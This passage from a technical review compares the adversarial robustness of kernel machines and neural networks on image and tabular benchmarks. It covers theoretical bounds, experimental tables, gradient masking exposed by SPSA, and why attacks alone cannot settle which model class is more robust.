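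A quadratic classifier has the score xᵀAx, which is linear in the products x_i x_j. Let S₊ and S₋ be the matrices that list the average of each product in the two classes. The corresponding bound is

ρ ≤ 2√(½K‖S₊ − S₋‖ₙ + 2KM²R),

where ‖·‖ₙ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and K limits how far the largest and smallest can differ in size. (The theorem has M instead of M², which makes no difference in the paper's experiments because every image has length 1.) Distinguishability now depends on how pixels vary together, so two classes with the same average image can still be far apart.

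Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with images of lines. Take a 2-by-2 image with pixels x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right. Class +1 has a vertical line and class −1 a horizontal one. Pixels on the line start at 1 and the others at 0, then every pixel is made 0.05 brighter in class +1 and 0.05 darker in class −1. The pixels add up to 2.2 in class +1 and 1.8 in class −1, so a linear classifier that checks whether the sum exceeds 2 is always right. Its boundary is 0.1 away from each image, since changing every pixel by 0.05 reaches it. The averages of the two classes are 0.2 apart, so the bound is also 0.1 and no linear classifier without errors can be more robust.

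The quadratic score (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the brightness. To change its sign, an attacker must reduce one of the two differences to zero, which takes a perturbation of length 1/√2, about 0.71. The quadratic bound with K = 1 is 2.19, which is consistent with this classifier but about three times this length.

The paper concludes that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. Its experiments with SVMs support this on only one of two tasks. The table shows test errors and estimates of ρ for telling the digits 4 and 5 apart and for telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10.

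| SVM kernel | Digits, error | Digits, ρ | Vehicles, error | Vehicles, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, h² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, h² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance to the nearest training image of the other class is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the vehicles. On the vehicles, the quadratic SVM is slightly less robust than the linear one, although the quadratic bound, ignoring errors, would allow a ρ of 0.87.

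Even if a class has a higher limit on robustness, training may not come close to it. A flexible class usually contains the fragile classifiers of the simpler class as well as more robust ones, and training for accuracy doesn't reward robustness. The bounds therefore show that linear classifiers must be fragile on some tasks, but they can't show that a more flexible class will be robust.

### Kernel machines against neural networks

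Yadav and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They trained ridge regression, SVMs and logistic regression with the Gaussian kernel and with the exponential kernel, which they call Laplacian. They also trained random-feature classifiers, recursive feature machines and three kinds of neural network: fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger one). They adversarially trained additional versions of the fully connected networks, LeNet and Gaussian logistic regression, using the gradient penalty described earlier for the logistic regression.

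The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, with all ten classes and with each of the 45 pairs of classes. Smaller experiments used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and three tables of non-image data. The attacks targeted the version of each type of model that had the highest ordinary accuracy on validation data.

White-box attacks, which use the model's gradients, took up to 100 steps. The black-box attack, SPSA, uses only the model's outputs. To estimate the gradient, it compares the loss at one point on each side of the current image along a random direction, and averages over 16 or 32 directions. Its purpose was to detect gradient masking, where a model seems robust only because its gradients mislead the attack.

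The most striking result is on KMNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, where Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for the adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for the adversarially trained fully connected network, 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM and 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression. On unperturbed images, logistic regression was less accurate than almost all the other models. Its adversarially trained version reached 88.4%, compared with 93.1% for the Gaussian SVM and 95.5% for an ordinarily trained LeNet.

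The adversarially trained networks were trained for a budget of only 16/255, so these figures come from a test two and a half times as severe as their training. The paper's appendix lists 3.9% for the Gaussian SVM at the test budget, not 16.2%, and 12.5% for Laplacian logistic regression. Some of the numbers may therefore belong to other models, and the 73.4% needs checking too. The appendix also omits KMNIST from its SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression.

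The appendix has fuller results for several models without adversarial training. The table gives percentages under white-box ℓ∞ attacks.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
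| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, all the kernel machines are far more accurate than both networks under attack at 8/255, and they lose at most about 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Gaussian logistic regression performs similarly, with 72.3% accuracy under attack and 87.0% without.

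The ranking of the models on KMNIST depends on the perturbation budget. WideResNet outperforms every kernel machine in the table at 8/255 but is the worst model at 20/255. LeNet outperforms the Gaussian SVM at every budget up to 40/255, which contradicts the paper's general statement that both kinds of kernel SVM outperform LeNet.

The advantage is weaker on CIFAR-10, where kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet matched the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and beat them under ℓ∞ attacks.

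On the Adult dataset, which involves predicting a person's income bracket, the fully connected network had 64.2% accuracy under the smallest attack, while kernel ridge regression had 51.2%. On data about phishing websites, the network had 42.0% accuracy and kernel ridge regression 31.1%, but a recursive feature machine had 63.5%. These accuracies cover only the altered examples that were still valid under the dataset's rules, so the models may have been tested on different examples.

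Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simpler datasets, on which kernel machines are competitive. Their results therefore provide little evidence about tasks such as ImageNet, where kernel machines on raw pixels would be too inaccurate to be worth attacking.

### Differences within one class

Models with the same kernel can differ greatly in robustness. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, Gaussian logistic regression is 22 points ahead of the Gaussian SVM, which is 24 points ahead of LeNet. So the choice of loss and tuning can matter about as much as the choice between a kernel machine and a neural network.

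In the common form, the length scale (the kernel's width, h) affects φ, while the loss and the penalty affect only w. The experiments varied all three together. For the SVM and ridge regression, the search covered length scales from 0.05 to 6 and several penalty strengths. For logistic regression, it covered length scales from 0.5 to 4 and several learning rates, which affect how far training gets before it stops. Stopping early keeps w short, much as a penalty does, so the logistic models' robustness and lower ordinary accuracy may come from a smoother score rather than from the loss itself.

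This explanation is also consistent with a result for ridge regression with the Laplacian kernel, where a strong penalty on w improved accuracy under large perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but reduced ordinary accuracy. Isolating the effect of the loss would require comparing models with the same kernel, length scale and ordinary accuracy.

This also helps make sense of earlier studies that disagree. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. Yadav and colleagues report that the Gaussian SVMs in that study were fragile, and reply that properly tuned kernel machines are robust. But their own Gaussian SVM was the least robust kernel machine in the table at 20/255, so the two studies disagree less about Gaussian SVMs than that reply suggests.

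Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, found that kernel parameters affect security in spam and PDF malware detection. They preferred settings whose decision functions enclose the legitimate data more tightly. This makes it harder to pass off malware as a legitimate file, but it also puts the boundary closer to legitimate files, so averaging robustness over both classes can hide the trade-off.

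### Learned features and random features

Recursive feature machines are kernel machines that learn part of their feature map. The table gives accuracies on SVHN for a Gaussian kernel machine before and after it learns features.

| ℓ∞ budget | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |

Learning features adds 20 points of ordinary accuracy, but the gain disappears at a perturbation size somewhere between 2/255 and 4/255. At 8/255, accuracy is more than a third lower with learned features than with fixed ones. Yadav and colleagues describe these machines as keeping nearly all the robustness of the original kernel, which is true on Fashion-MNIST, where they were competitive. More rounds of feature learning also made Laplacian machines less robust.

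With random features for the Gaussian kernel, robustness rose steadily with the number of features. A classifier with 50,000 features had 42.9% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a perturbation size of 8/255, which is higher than LeNet's accuracy but well below that of the exact kernel with the logistic loss.

This seems to conflict with a theoretical result. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the error of adversarially trained random-feature regression under attack, in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and features all grow in proportion. The formula implies that having many more parameters than examples can make robustness worse. Yadav and colleagues say their experiments cast doubt on whether this happens in practice, and suggest that the theory's assumption about the features is too pessimistic.

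The two results can both be right. The theory is about adversarially trained models that predict a number, while the experiments used ordinary training and classification. The theory also predicts harm at high ratios of features to training examples, and the ratios in the experiments were low. The ten-class experiments used 10,000 to 60,000 features and about 60,000 training images, or at most about one feature per image. The two-class experiments used up to 20,000 features for about 12,000 images, or about 1.7 per image. Testing the prediction would require adversarially trained models with many times more features than examples.

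### When gradients mislead the attack

Random features for the Laplacian kernel looked extremely robust until the black-box attack. The table shows the accuracy on KMNIST of a classifier with 50,000 of these features.

| ℓ∞ budget | White-box attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

An attack that sees less of the model should not do better, so the gradients must have pointed the white-box attack in poor directions. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of the random vectors r, which for the Laplacian kernel includes some enormous values. Suppose one feature is cos(10,000x) for a single pixel x. It completes a cycle whenever x changes by about 0.0006. Its slope can reach 10,000 and dominate the gradient, although the feature cannot change by more than 2. SPSA compares points 0.002 apart,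 so this feature can contribute at most 2/0.002 = 1,000 to the estimated slope. This gives more influence to the slower features that matter over longer distances.

For the other models, SPSA was weaker than the white-box attacks, and the paper takes this as evidence that their gradients were not misleading. This evidence is limited because SPSA is a weak attack. On KMNIST at 40/255, it left the Gaussian SVM with 58.9% accuracy, while the white-box attack left it with 3.9%. If misleading gradients had weakened the white-box attack by 50 percentage points against another model, SPSA could have failed to reveal it. SPSA also uses only scores close to the current image, so where the score is nearly flat, it can fail for the same reason as a white-box attack.

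Gaussian kernels can produce such flat regions when the length scale is small. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) attacked Gaussian SVMs trained on two sets of digits and on spam. Narrowing the kernel past a certain point made the attack much less likely to succeed within 30 steps, without hurting ordinary accuracy. They explain that the attack stalls, or even moves away from the boundary, in the gaps between the training examples of different classes.

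The earlier kernel machine with score k(x, (0,0)) − k(x, (2,0)) shows how this happens. Its boundary is the line x₁ = 1 for every length scale h, so the input (0, 0.1) is always at distance 1. With h = 1, the score falls fastest in the direction (0.27, 0.09), which is mostly towards the boundary. With h = 0.3, the direction of fastest decrease has a first coordinate of about five billionths and a second of 1.05. A gradient attack then moves almost parallel to the boundary and gets almost no closer, so the classifier would appear much more robust even though its robustness has not changed.

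Narrower kernels also appear more robust in other experiments. In the table from Fawzi and colleagues, reducing h² from 1 to 0.1 doubled the estimated distance for the digits, and Yadav and colleagues found that smaller length scales generally made Laplacian machines more robust. Both studies used attacks that follow local slopes, so part of these gains may come from failed attacks. A simple check is to start from a correctly classified image of another class and search along the line back to the original. In the example, a search from (2, 0) finds the boundary at a distance of about 1, whatever the length scale.

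### Data for which the best classifier is known

Nobody knows how robust an accurate classifier of real images could be. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by making datasets from known distributions. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each class of face or digit images and drew new images from the fitted mixtures. The most accurate possible classifier for these new images picks the class whose mixture gives the image the higher probability density, which a computer can calculate directly.

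Even this classifier can be fragile if one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Suppose the only feature has mean 0 in both classes, with standard deviation 0.01 in class +1 and 1 in class −1. The most accurate classifier predicts +1 when the feature is within 0.03 of zero. It is right about 98.7% of the time, but every input it assigns to class +1 is within 0.03 of the boundary. For data like these, any classifier that is much more robust must be less accurate.

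Richardson and Weiss therefore also made 15 datasets in which the smallest spread is the same everywhere, so that the best classifier is robust, and trained other models on them. On the task of recognising whether a face is smiling, successful attacks needed the following average ℓ2 perturbations:

| Classifier | Average perturbation |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.14 |
| Gaussian SVM | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
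| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

The network was accurate but fragile on all 15 datasets. Making it wider or deeper did not make it more robust, and neither did training it on up to a million images. The linear SVM was fragile because the best boundary is curved, as Fawzi and colleagues' argument would suggest.

These experiments are the best evidence that the class of model matters, because a robust and accurate classifier existed but training the network did not produce one. However, the Gaussian SVM succeeded only with a suitable length scale, and the artificial images come from mixtures of Gaussian distributions, which may suit a Gaussian kernel especially well. Richardson and Weiss report the same trend on real images, but the Gaussian SVM's results on KMNIST were no better than LeNet's.

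### Why attacks cannot settle the ranking

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When an attack lowers LeNet's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 26.9%, it has produced an altered image for each additional error, so the network is certainly fragile at that budget. Laplacian logistic regression has 73.0% accuracy under attack, but its robust accuracy could be lower, even below LeNet's 26.9%.

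Yadav and colleagues recognise that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth scores, and gradient attacks work well on smooth scores. But in the example with h = 0.3, the score is smooth and the attack still fails, because the score is flat.

A certificate would provide the missing lower bound, but the paper computes none. Existing SVM verifiers have certified Gaussian models on MNIST up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, or about 8/255. The Fashion-MNIST results differ so much at this same budget, and a verifier could test at least the Gaussian SVMs there. If it certified more than 26.9% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust, the SVM would be provably more robust than this LeNet at 8/255.
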